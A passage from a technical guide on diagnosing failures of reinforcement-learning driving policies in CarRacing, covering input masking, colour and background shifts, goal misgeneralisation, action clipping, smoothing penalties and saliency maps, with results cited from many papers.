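de Haan and colleagues offer a way to test many inputs together. They train a single network while randomly switching its inputs on and off, and also tell it which ones are on. They then run it with different combinations and fit a linear regression of the return on the switches. CarRacing's dashboard has eight indicators if each wheel counts separately, which makes 256 combinations, but the regression needs only a sample of them. A coefficient of −20 for the score, to take a made-up number, would mean that showing it costs the policy 20 points on average. Replacing the return with the wrong-way rate would make the test more specific.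 The network never meets an unfamiliar mask, although it too is a new policy.

Memory needs a similar check. If a recurrent policy goes the wrong way less often than one with stacked frames, the reason could be its memory or another difference between the networks. The investigator can wipe the hidden state as the car gets back onto the road, let it refill for a few frames and see which way the car drives. If the wrong-way rate jumps, the hidden state probably contained the direction of travel. Wiping it at a similar moment during normal driving shows how much disruption the reset causes by itself.

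The most thorough test replaces the picture with exact information from the simulator, as *APC-RL* does. Two of its inputs show when the car faces backwards: the angle between car and road is close to 180°, and the next five points on the centre line are behind the car. A standard algorithm reached about 900 points with these inputs after roughly 250,000 steps. However, that result came from a single fixed track and the paper doesn't report wrong-way driving, so it doesn't show whether exact information prevents it. A proper comparison would train policies with the picture and policies with exact information, using the same algorithm and the same random tracks. It would also train a policy with the picture plus the angle, to check whether direction alone makes the difference.

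| Change | If the behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the speed bar | The policy uses the bar to judge speed | It uses motion between frames, or ignores speed |
| Freeze the steering bar | The policy depends on its own recent steering | Copying from the bar is unlikely |
| Print a false score | The policy responds to apparent progress | The score is probably irrelevant |
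| Add memory and retrain | The stack probably lacked something from the past | The policy may not have learned to use its memory |
| Add the exact angle and retrain | The policy could not work out its direction from the picture | Look at the reward, the training experience or control of the car |

The last test works best on spins around the middle of a lap. Near the start, a policy earns little extra reward by turning round, even if it has exact information about its heading.

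## Testing whether a change in appearance is the cause

A policy can have all the information it needs and still fail because the scene looks different from the one in training, even if the road, the car's physics and the reward are unchanged. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use.

In CarRacing's default colours, road and grass differ only in their green value, so a network could identify the road by its low green value alone. If the grass turned blue, with a green value as low as the road's, such a network would treat the whole picture as road. This example is hypothetical, and a real network may combine several cues.

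An unfamiliar scene can lead to three outcomes:

| Outcome | Speed | Path | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives badly | Varies | Wanders or slides off the road | The policy no longer detects the road reliably |
| Stops | Near zero | Ends early | The new picture leads to too little gas or too much brake |
| Drives well towards the wrong thing | Normal | Steadily follows something other than the road | The policy identifies the road by a feature that something else shares |

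Different failures often produce similar scores. For example, a parked car and a car driving smoothly along a fake lane both collect almost no tiles, so the log needs to include speed and position.

A scripted driver can also help check that the change affected only the appearance, because its score should then be the same before and after. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins et al., 2026) describes a policy that could serve as a similar control, because its only inputs are past rewards and actions. It averaged 775 ± 225 in CarRacing with the original colours and 716 ± 264 with different ones, over 50 trials each. The policy receives no images, so colour can't explain the gap, which is only 1.2 times its standard error. These scores use a denser reward than the standard one, so they aren't comparable with others.

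In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) replayed the same actions on the same track with two grass colours, which gave pairs of frames that differed only in colour. To find where a policy goes wrong, an investigator can run it on both frames of each pair and subtract its actions, which would show the effect of colour alone. The differences might be largest in bends, for example, or where the road fills little of the picture.

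### Three changes to the scene

An early test of this kind comes from *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. It made three changes to CarRacing:

- **Colours:** At the start of each episode, it drew two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. It added one to all three colour values of the road and the other to those of the grass, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes each of them lighter or darker by up to 51 levels out of 255.
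- **Side bars:** It put a black bar 75 pixels wide on each side of the 1000-pixel window. In the policy's smaller picture, each bar is about seven pixels wide.
- **Blob:** It added a red blob at a fixed position ahead of the car and to its right.

Four trained agents drove 100 episodes under each condition without retraining. The first was Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models agent. The second had the same network design, but a genetic algorithm trained all its parts together. The third was the PPO policy from *Car Racing with PyTorch*. The fourth was the paper's own agent, which selects ten small patches of the picture and steers using only their positions.

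| Agent | Original | Colours | Side bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Patch-selecting agent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

PPO hardly reacted to the blob but lost 360 points when the colours changed. The World Models agent handled the colour change better than PPO, but the side bars nearly stopped it from scoring. Passing one appearance test is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will do on another.

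The paper suggests that the World Models agent is sensitive because its compression step learned to reconstruct whole pictures, so it encodes bars and blobs even though they don't matter for driving. The genetic algorithm and PPO instead trained their agents' vision for the driving task. This explanation is plausible, but the agents also differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't test it separately.

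The comparison also favours the patch-selecting agent because, as the paper acknowledges, the changes were chosen to suit attention-based methods. The blob was placed on the right so that it would cover less of the road, and the patch-selecting agent attends mostly to the left. Moving the blob to the left would make the test harder.

### What the spread shows

PPO's result of 505 ± 464 under the colour changes is easy to misread as mediocre driving. Suppose instead that 55% of episodes are good laps worth 900 points and the other 45% score zero. Then

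mean = 0.55 × 900 = 495,

standard deviation = 900 × √(0.55 × 0.45) = 448.

This is close to the reported result, although no episode in the example scores anywhere near 495.

Other mixtures are possible, but most of their scores must also be near the two extremes. If the scores were spread evenly between −100 and 950, the standard deviation would be only 303. The largest possible standard deviation for scores in that range with a mean of 505 is 519, which would require every episode to score either −100 or 950.

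The World Models agent scored 166 ± 137 with side bars, which is a different kind of failure. A mixture of 900-point laps and zeros with the same mean would have a standard deviation of about 349. The actual standard deviation is much smaller, so the agent must have done badly in nearly every episode.

If the policy fails with the side bars, watching a few episodes should be enough to see what goes wrong. For a failure with the changed colours, the investigator should save each episode's two random numbers and plot the good and bad episodes against them. If the failures cluster where the grass is dark, for instance, the next step is to darken only the grass.

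Some colour changes also make the road hard to see in greyscale. Normally the road is about 60 grey levels darker than the darker grass. Based on the size of the colour changes, this difference should fall below 15 levels, or reverse, in about 16% of episodes. If the PPO policy used greyscale, this could explain some of its failures, but probably not all.

### The fake lane

In the same paper's fake-lane case, the extra lane ran parallel to the real one and had a different blue value. The patch-selecting agent attended to the extra lane and then crossed to it.

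The agent's design may explain this. The part that steers receives the positions of the selected patches but not their contents, so once those patches lie on the fake lane, it can't use their colour to tell that the lane is the wrong one. It also wouldn't have learned to choose between two lanes, because there was only ever one in training.

This is an illustration, with no score or count of how often the car crossed over. An investigator could measure that by running the policy on 100 tracks with a fake lane and varying the lane's colour, side and distance. If the car crosses over just as often when both lanes are grey, the unusual colour isn't the cause. If it crosses only when the fake lane is on the left, position probably matters.

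*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure with stronger evidence. The researchers trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

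They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains skilful in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal, so it earns little reward. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the network doesn't have to represent a goal internally. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent loses the skill itself.

Their maze experiment is closer to the fake-lane case because the agent had to choose between two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour. The patch-selecting agent in the fake-lane case instead followed something road-shaped despite its unfamiliar colour. Which cue an agent follows depends on its network and training, so each policy needs its own test.

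To establish goal misgeneralisation in CarRacing, the investigator would need to show that the car still drives skilfully on the fake lane, at about the same speed and distance from the lane's centre as on a normal road. The return should also be low. If it is high, the reward itself probably has a loophole, as in the boat race.

The critic's prediction does not reliably show what the policy is pursuing. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. A rise in the prediction as the car nears a fake lane would therefore not prove that the car crosses over because of the higher predicted value.

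More varied training can help. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that continued learning in the test levels without any reward information there. The equivalent of the random coin placement in CarRacing is to add a fake lane that gives no reward to a small share of training episodes, but 2% may not be enough.

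### Videos, pictures and noise

The patch-selecting agent did much worse when the whole background changed. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* replaced the grass with YouTube videos, and in one example the car stopped while the agent attended to a cat. With random noise as the background, the agent scored −58 ± 12.

In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) trained agents from scratch on the noisy background. The agents scored 452 ± 210 when they could select five patches, 577 ± 243 with ten and 660 ± 259 with twenty. They drove moderately well even though they selected only patches of noise and never the road. Tang and Ha explain that the agent seems to estimate the lane's position from the number of selected patches on each side of the screen. Attention to the background is therefore not always a distraction, since the background also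 shows where the road isn't. Tang and Ha released their modified tracks as a test suite called CarRacingExtension.

*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) repeated the background test with four still pictures. It compared the patch-selecting agent with NetRand, a method that randomises part of the network to make the policy less dependent on appearance, and with a combination of the two. It also tested a new agent that can handle picture patches in any order.

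| Agent | Normal grass | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-selecting | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| Both combined | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| Any-order patches | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

The combined agent scored 709 with the picture of Mt. Fuji and −51 with another, so a developer who had tested it only on Mt. Fuji would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

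On a hypothetical 300-tile track, a car would score −81 if it touched about six tiles and then no more before time ran out. The spread of only 4 points suggests nearly every episode went the same way. An average of −107 means the car left the playfield at least sometimes, because it can't otherwise score below −100.

### More left turns than right

Appearance can also differ between the left and right of the picture. Every CarRacing lap runs anticlockwise, so the car turns 360° more to the left than to the right. If a track's right-hand bends add up to 200°, for example, its left-hand bends add up to 560°. The policy therefore gets less training on right-hand bends.

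The patch-selecting agent attended mostly to the left side of the road, which the paper attributes to the anticlockwise laps. This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment with clockwise tracks. Because anticlockwise laps contain more left turns than right, training on them could also cause a policy to take right-hand bends badly, or to turn left whenever it loses the road.

A mirror test can check for such a bias. The investigator flips every picture left to right before the network receives it, then reverses the sign of the steering before sending it to the simulator. In the five-action variant, the investigator swaps the left and right actions instead. The car still drives anticlockwise, but the policy receives pictures of a clockwise lap. If the policy treats both directions alike, it should score about the same on the same tracks with and without the flip.

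The test also works on saved pictures, using the measure

bias = average of ½ × [s(o) + s(flipped o)],

where s is the policy's mean steering command. Suppose it is −0.30 on a picture of a left-hand bend and +0.20 on the mirrored picture. The bias for that pair is −0.05, a slight pull to the left. A symmetrical policy would steer equally hard in both directions and have a bias of zero.

Mirroring the whole image would reverse the score's digits and move the dashboard's bars, so the investigator should flip only the part above the dashboard, then redraw the steering and rotation bars with their directions reversed. Masking the dashboard is simpler, but the unflipped test then needs the same mask for a fair comparison. If the policy takes a stack of frames, the investigator must flip every frame in it, or the apparent motion will be wrong.

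If the test shows a bias, mirroring half of the training episodes would give the policy equal practice in both directions. Mirroring preserves the faint stripes on untouched road because it doesn't change the order of the tiles ahead of the car.

### Randomising the colours

The usual remedy for sensitivity to colour is to vary the colours during training. CarRacing has a built-in option for this, domain_randomize. According to the source code, it chooses new colours for the road and the background at every reset, drawing each red, green and blue value at random between 0 and 210.

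The road and background colours are drawn independently, so they can be similar. Based on a calculation from the code, their greyscale values differ by less than 15 levels in about one episode in five. Failures on those tracks may occur because the road is hard to see, so the investigator should check the contrast before attributing them to the policy.

Too much variation can also prevent learning. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Slaoui, Clements and colleagues trained PPO on CarRacing while changing part of the background to any possible colour, and the policy failed to learn. A variant that trained only on the colours with below-average scores also failed. CarRacing's built-in randomisation option covers a smaller range of background colours but also changes the road, so this result doesn't show whether training with it would fail too.

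Training on only a few colours can leave a policy unprepared for new ones. Ricciardi and colleagues trained policies on green, red and yellow grass, changing the colour after every reset. The policies averaged 839 ± 127 on green and 900 ± 32 on red, but only 158 ± 106 on blue, which was absent from training. Policies trained directly on blue averaged 852 ± 48, so blue grass is no harder in itself.

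*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis that also presents this experiment, takes it as evidence that exposure to variation doesn't produce this kind of generalisation. That conclusion seems too broad with only three colours. Green, red and yellow grass would all normally have a high red or green value, so a policy could learn to treat anything low in both as road, including blue grass. Training with a few bluish colours, but not the exact blue of the test, would help decide between the two explanations.

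A later experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the first half of the network. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split trained policies after the convolutional layers and joined the first half of one to the second half of another. Joining the halves directly failed even when both came from policies trained on green grass, where the average was 175 ± 304, so that failure is not evidence about colour.

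They then used paired frames to fit a simple mathematical conversion between the two halves. With this conversion, the joined policies averaged between 786 and 859 for every combination of green, red and blue. The second half of a policy trained on green grass could therefore drive on blue grass once the features it received were converted. However, the first half had to come from a policy trained on blue, so the method can't prepare a policy for a colour nobody anticipated.

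### Training for consistent responses

Instead of asking the policy to learn to drive in many colours, a developer can train it on the normal colours and penalise it for responding differently to recoloured copies. Slaoui and colleagues did this by minimising

total loss = PPO loss + λ × average of ‖f(o) − f(o′)‖²,

where o is a normal picture, o′ is the same picture with different colours, f is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy learned to drive and also did well on a wide range of backgrounds, with a larger λ giving better results on new colours. The penalty covers only the kinds of change included in the copies, so it gives no reason to expect that the policy would ignore a fake lane.

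Sun, Tu and colleagues also train for consistent attention in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method finds the pixels that most affect the predicted return, hides the rest, and trains the network to make the same prediction from what remains. It does this with both normal and altered pictures, and penalises the policy if its actions differ between the two. They report an average improvement of 69% over earlier methods on CARLA, a realistic driving simulator.

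They also prove a limit on how much return a policy can lose in a new scene if its actions stay similar. The limit is the difference between the action distributions multiplied by 2εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage of any action. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a difference of 0.1, the limit is 1980 points of discounted return. Normal driving in CarRacing earns only about 127, so the proof supports the general idea, but the limit is too loose to be useful here.

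Another approach is to start with a vision network already trained on millions of ordinary images. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) trained driving policies in CARLA in bright, clear weather and tested them in fog, rain and darkness. Under the most severe changes, policies with pre-trained vision did much better than those trained from scratch, both in driving and in a robot-arm task. Retraining only the last quarter of the vision network's layers gave the best average performance.

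Pre-trained vision doesn't always help. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study with milder changes in which it made generalisation worse. In their own driving task, the pre-trained network CLIP, with its weights left unchanged, performed worse than all the others even in clear weather, possibly because it gives too little information about where things are. In CarRacing, the position of the road's edge matters more than recognising objects, so a developer would need to check ordinary driving as well as performance in unfamiliar colours.

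## Zigzag steering, full-on pedals and loss of grip

Zigzags, full-on pedals and skids can start at any step from the network's output to the car's movement, so a policy can locate the road correctly and still drive badly. The network outputs a probability distribution, the code samples an action from it and clips that action to the allowed range, and the car then takes time to respond.

### From the network to the pedals

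Most PPO policies with continuous actions use a Gaussian, the bell-shaped normal distribution. Each action has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the code samples

a = μ + σz,

where z is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1. Because a Gaussian has no limits, a steering sample can be 1.7 even though full right is 1. The code then clips the sample, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed value.

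*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) describes how clipping moves all the probability beyond an action limit onto the limit itself. A Gaussian with one peak can therefore produce executed actions with a spike at each limit.

Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, combined gas and brake into one number, from −1 for full brake to 1 for full gas. Without this, their agents pressed both pedals at once and didn't learn to drive.

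| Executed command | Share of sampled actions |
|---|---|
| Full gas | 42.1% |
| Partial gas | 36.7% |
| Partial brake | 17.6% |
| Full brake | 3.6% |

If the policy uses its mean action instead, it holds a steady 80% gas. The sampled commands average 61% gas, but with a new sample on every frame, the wheels receive only about 24%. This is because, according to the source code, the gas can rise by at most 0.1 per frame but falls immediately, so each touch of the brake resets it to zero. Switching this network from sampled to mean actions would therefore more than triple the gas the wheels receive.

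Petrazzini and Antonelo found a large difference of this kind when they trained five Gaussian agents on CarRacing and tested each for 100 episodes. The agents averaged 890.5 points with sampled actions, but with mean actions they averaged only 370.4 and failed to follow the track. Too much gas is a plausible cause, though they didn't test it. In a drive they analysed for their 2026 paper, about 73% of a Gaussian policy's samples fell outside the allowed range, so at least in that drive the sampled actions were far from the means.

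A developer who trains with sampled actions and tests with mean actions could easily mistake this problem for poor vision.

### Learning from clipped actions

Clipping also makes learning noisier. When an action turns out well, the update moves the mean towards it by an amount proportional to (a − μ)/σ². In the pedal example, samples of 1.2 and 2.0 both result in full gas, but the second moves the mean three times as far. Fujita and Maeda remove this noise by using the total probability beyond the limit, so both samples move the mean equally. Their method generally learned better than the usual one on simulated robots.

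Researchers disagree about whether clipping also biases learning. Petrazzini and Antonelo say it does, and give a formula in which the bias depends on Q(h) − Q(a), where Q is the expected return after an action, h is the limit and a is a sample beyond it. But the simulator executes both as h, so the difference should be zero. Fujita and Maeda prove that the usual estimate is correct on average, and *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise treats clipping as part of the environment. Their argument seems right, provided the training code keeps the original sample. It is worth checking whether the code instead stores the clipped action and calculates the probability of that, because the estimate is then biased.

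The mean can also drift outwards and the spread can widen. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a wider spread produces more samples beyond the limits, which widen the spread further. Once nearly every sample lies beyond the same limit, the executed action hardly varies, so training reveals little about whether a gentler action would be better.

PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness to keep the policy exploring, can add to the problem. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) points out that PPO code commonly measures the randomness before bounding the action. A wider Gaussian then always gets a larger bonus, even if the extra width mostly sends more actions to the limits. For example, with a mean of 0, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the share of samples outside the range −1 to 1 from 32% to 74%.

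One remedy is the Beta distribution, which has no probability outside a fixed range. Its density is proportional to

x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1), for x between 0 and 1,

and the code stretches x to the range of the action. The network outputs α and β instead of a mean and spread. If both are above 1, the distribution has a single peak. If both are below 1, it piles up at the two ends, as *CaRL* (2025) explains, so a Beta policy can still jump between extremes.

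In Petrazzini and Antonelo's tests, all five Beta agents averaged above 900 with sampled actions, but none of the Gaussian agents did. With mean actions, the Beta agents averaged 816.1, which was more than twice the Gaussian score but still below their own score with sampled actions. A bounded distribution therefore reduces the gap between sampled and mean actions but doesn't eliminate it. *CaRL*, which trained policies for simulated city driving, also found in preliminary experiments that the Gaussian did much worse than the Beta.

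### When extremes are the best choice

Full-on actions are not always a sign that something went wrong in training. Control engineers call switching between extremes bang-bang control, and Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why it can be optimal. Suppose the action a changes the state s at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a,

and the reward depends only on the state. Let p be the value, over the rest of the drive, of a small change in the state. The only part of the total that depends on the action is then p × g(s) × a. This is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end of the range. If p × g(s) is positive, the best action is the maximum, and if it is negative, the minimum.

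If using the controls carries a penalty proportional to the size of the action, the best action can be to do nothing, as well as either extreme. If the penalty is proportional to the square of that size, the best action is generally somewhere between the extremes.

CarRacing's reward doesn't penalise steering or using the pedals, so the argument partly applies, for example to full gas on a long straight. But the argument assumes that doubling an action doubles its effect, which stops being true when the tyres reach the limit of their grip.

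The argument also doesn't determine the best action when p × g(s) is zero. This is roughly the case for a car in the middle of a straight road, because steering either way is equally bad. A controller limited to extreme actions then has to switch rapidly between them to keep the car straight. Engineers call this chattering, and it would look like zigzagging.

To test how much trained policies rely on extreme actions, Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in four algorithms, including PPO, with a distribution that can only choose the minimum or maximum of each action. The restricted policies did about as well as the Gaussian ones on most of the simulated robot tasks. The Gaussian policies also tended to use extreme actions, but on a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, they switched to actions near zero once the pole was upright.

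Exploration could explain these results, since large actions take a robot to more places, which might make up for a cruder final policy. To test this, the researchers trained student policies to copy a finished Gaussian policy. Students limited to extreme actions did nearly as well as unrestricted ones on every task except a walking humanoid. The finished policies were therefore using mostly extreme actions, so exploration alone can't explain the results.

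But exploration did matter when rewards were rare and large actions carried a penalty. The Gaussian policies learned to reduce the penalty and never found the reward. The policies limited to extreme actions couldn't avoid the penalty, so they kept moving and solved the tasks. In CarRacing, a penalty added to discourage full-on pedals could similarly teach the policy to keep the car still.

Seyde and colleagues suggest that extreme actions work because a robot's body smooths out sudden jumps. CarRacing's steering also smooths them out. The source code limits the front wheels to a turning speed of 3 radians per second and an angle of 0.4 radians (23°) on either side. These limits imply that going from full left to full right takes about 13 frames, and that a single frame moves the wheels by at most 3.4°. If a log shows steering that flips between −1 and 1 on every frame, the wheels are only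 moving slightly back and forth. The code also treats the command as a target angle in radians, so 0.5 and 1 have the same effect because both are beyond the 0.4 limit.

### Penalising sudden changes

Other researchers treat the jumping as a fault. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can appear even when the best policy is smooth. In their simplest task, the agent sees the gap between its position and a target, and its action is added directly to its position, so the best action equals the gap. The trained agents instead learned a nearly all-or-nothing response and oscillated around the target.

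Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective J:

J − λ_T × ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖ − λ_S × ‖μ(s) − μ(s̄)‖,

where μ is the policy's action, s′ is the next state and s̄ is a slightly altered copy of s. The first penalty discourages changes over time, and the second discourages different actions in similar situations. The two λ values set their strength. On a real drone, policies trained this way drew 4.9 amps, compared with 22.9 for an earlier controller whose reward had been tuned for smoothness. They followed the pilot's commands less closely, however, with an average error of 9.3 degrees per second instead of 5.2.

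Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether the second penalty is necessary. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they use only the penalty on changes over time and increase it steadily from zero during training. On five simulated tasks with two algorithms, this method lowered a measure of high-frequency action by 63% on average, without a significant loss of return. It also helped when they added noise to the observations. They explain that when two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other.

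Mysore and colleagues found the opposite on their drone, where both penalties together gave much smoother flight than the time penalty alone. The gradual increase and the move from simulation to a real machine may each explain some of the difference. CarRacing has no sensor noise, so the simpler penalty seems a reasonable first choice.

Smoothness penalties can still reduce performance. *Athena-WBC* (2026) removed them from a humanoid robot's reward. The robot then followed reference movements successfully more often, but its actions contained more high-frequency energy in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. If a CarRacing policy retrained with a smoothness penalty stops zigzagging and keeps its score, the zigzag probably wasn't useful. If the score falls, either some of the rapid steering was useful or the penalty interfered with learning. Increasing the penalty gradually makes the second explanation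 less likely.

### How a small error becomes a spin

Each action changes the next picture, so one error can lead to another. If the policy applies gas in a bend, the rear wheels have less grip left for cornering and may start to slide outwards. The car then turns more sharply than its front wheels are steering it, and the road swings across the picture. This view is rare in normal driving, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong. If a wheel reaches the grass, it has even less grip.

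A small change in speed or grip can make the car spin instead of wobble, because it can determine whether the car's deviation shrinks or grows from frame to frame. To take hypothetical rates, a deviation that shrinks by 5% per frame falls to 8% of its original size after a second, while one that grows by 5% per frame becomes 11 times as large.

PPO policies get practice at recovering from skids early in training, when they drive badly. But each update uses only recent driving, so once a policy has learned to stay on the road, it gets less and less of this practice and may lose the skill.

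Controllers without a neural network can fail this way too. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) raced small real cars on a floor with 30% to 39% less grip than the training floors. A conventional controller entered some corners too fast, overcorrected, slid and came out slowly. Learned policies that had 15 minutes to adapt to the floor took wider lines and lapped faster.

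A steering delay can start the same chain of errors. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained one policy in a simulator that left out the delay in the car's steering and motor. On the real car it steered too late and averaged 6.79 seconds a lap, compared with 5.77 for a policy trained with the delay. CarRacing policies do train with a steering delay, but one that can't see the wheels' current angle may still steer further before its last command has taken full effect.

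### Too few actions to recover

A coarse set of actions limits how well a policy can correct a slide. *Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation* used five actions, with steering only at full left or full right. Its policy couldn't brake and steer together, and it had trouble with slow turns. In one clip, the car needs a second attempt to return to the road.

In the official five-action variant, the steering strength looks more moderate but still turns the wheels all the way. The other actions all return the wheels towards the centre. The policy therefore has to alternate between steering and another action to follow a gentle bend, so rapid switching in its log is normal.

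The restricted policies in the experiments by Seyde and colleagues also used only extremes, but they chose the value of each control separately, so a similar driving policy could brake and steer at once. The lack of combinations may matter more than the lack of fine steps. Adding "brake and steer left" and "brake and steer right" to the set, retraining, and comparing recoveries from the same skids would test this. The developer reports that training still works well with about 16 actions.

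### Tests on the car

The first test is to plot steering against time, together with the car's distance from the centre line. The frequency content of the steering helps to distinguish a rapid tremor from a slow weave. Mysore and colleagues summarise it as

smoothness score = 2 / (n × f_s) × sum of (M_i × f_i),

where M_i is the strength of the signal at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of actions per second. Lower is smoother. Unlike the jerkiness measure, it gives the most weight to the fastest changes. In CarRacing, steering that flips on every frame has a frequency of 25 Hz, so it counts 25 times as much as an equally strong weave at 1 Hz. Yet the weave moves the whole car and the tremor barely moves the wheels. For a visible zigzag, the frequencies in the car's position are more informative than the score.

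The next step is to drive the same tracks once with sampled actions and once with mean actions. If the zigzag disappears with mean actions, random sampling was the cause. If the driving gets worse, the investigator can keep the mean steering but hold the gas at the average level the car actually received under sampling. If this improves the driving, excess gas is the likely cause.

To measure recovery, the investigator can turn the car by 5° on a straight and compare its path with an undisturbed run from the same state. The recovery time is how long the two paths take to rejoin. The test needs repeating at several speeds, with the gas on and off. Disturbing the steering command instead is less reliable, because it has no effect if the wheels are already heading for full lock.

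Changing the timing and grip can narrow down the cause further:

- **Delay:** Hold every action back by two frames, then four. A zigzag caused by late corrections should become slower and wider, while one caused by random sampling has no regular rhythm to change.
- **Frame skip:** Try skips of two and four frames, but keep the original spacing of the stacked pictures so that the apparent speed stays the same.
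- **Friction:** Scale the grip limit in the source code up and down by 10% and 20%. If the spins stop with slightly more grip but the zigzag continues, they probably have different causes.

Extreme actions don't necessarily make a policy fragile. Seyde and colleagues tested policies with delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings, and with less frequent control. The policies limited to extreme actions were about as robust as the Gaussian ones.

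One way to test whether the jumps affect the driving is to filter the actions, for example by executing 70% of the previous filtered action plus 30% of the new one. If the jumps disappear and the car follows the same path, they had little effect. If the car crashes, the result is ambiguous, because the filter adds a delay of about two frames that was absent in training. Filtering is also not a safe repair. When Mysore and colleagues filtered a well-trained policy on their simplest task, two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control.

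### A fault or a fast line

Rough steering can go with fast driving. In an early comparison, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a neural driver in the racing simulator TORCS, then searched for a short, readable program that imitated it.

| Track | Steering spread, neural | Steering spread, program | Lap time, neural | Lap time, program |
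|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |

The spread is the standard deviation of the steering over the race. On a scale from −1 to 1 it can't exceed 1, so the neural driver must have spent most of its time on Aalborg near full lock. However, the spread doesn't depend on the order of the steering values, so one long left turn followed by one long right turn would give the same result as constant flipping between left and right.

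The neural driver was faster on both training tracks, but it crashed on all four tracks it hadn't trained on, while the program finished all four. The neural driver's rough steering may have contributed to its speed or been unrelated to it. The comparison doesn't show which, because the two drivers differed in much more than smoothness.

A line that training favoured because it saves time should recur at similar bends and lead to a faster exit, though the time saved may only appear later. In the races by Czechmanowski and colleagues, the learned policy took a tighter arc than an expert human driver and gained nothing at first. But the arc put the car in a better position, and the policy gained about 0.14 seconds over the next six metres. Timing only the first bend would have missed this gain. A fault should vary more from lap to lap and lose time even when the following stretch is counted.

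Driving near the limit of grip can be fast but risky. Czechmanowski and colleagues found that policies trained with more variation in friction left the track less often but lapped more slowly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that sliding through bends saves a CarRacing policy 36 frames a lap, or 3.6 points, and that a spin loses it 200 frames, or 20 points. Sliding then raises the average score as long as it causes a spin in fewer than 18% of episodes. If it causes a spin in 10% of episodes, removing the slides would lower the policy's average score.

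## Finding out which parts of the picture the policy uses

Most of the tests so far check a suspected cause, such as the score display, the colour of the grass or too much gas. An investigator who doesn't have a suspected cause can look for one with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture affects one of the network's outputs. For example, if a car leaves a straight road whenever a pale patch appears in the grass, and the patch is bright on the saliency map for steering, the patch is worth testing as a cause.

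A single map covers a single picture, so an investigator needs maps of many pictures to study a recurring behaviour.

### Three kinds of saliency map

The simplest kind uses gradients. For a picture x and an output F, the saliency of pixel n is

S_n = |∂F(x) / ∂x_n|,

which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. *Carl-Lead* (2021) applied this formula to a driving policy that senses its surroundings by lidar, with the highest predicted return as F. While the car braked for traffic at a junction, the map highlighted the surrounding vehicles.

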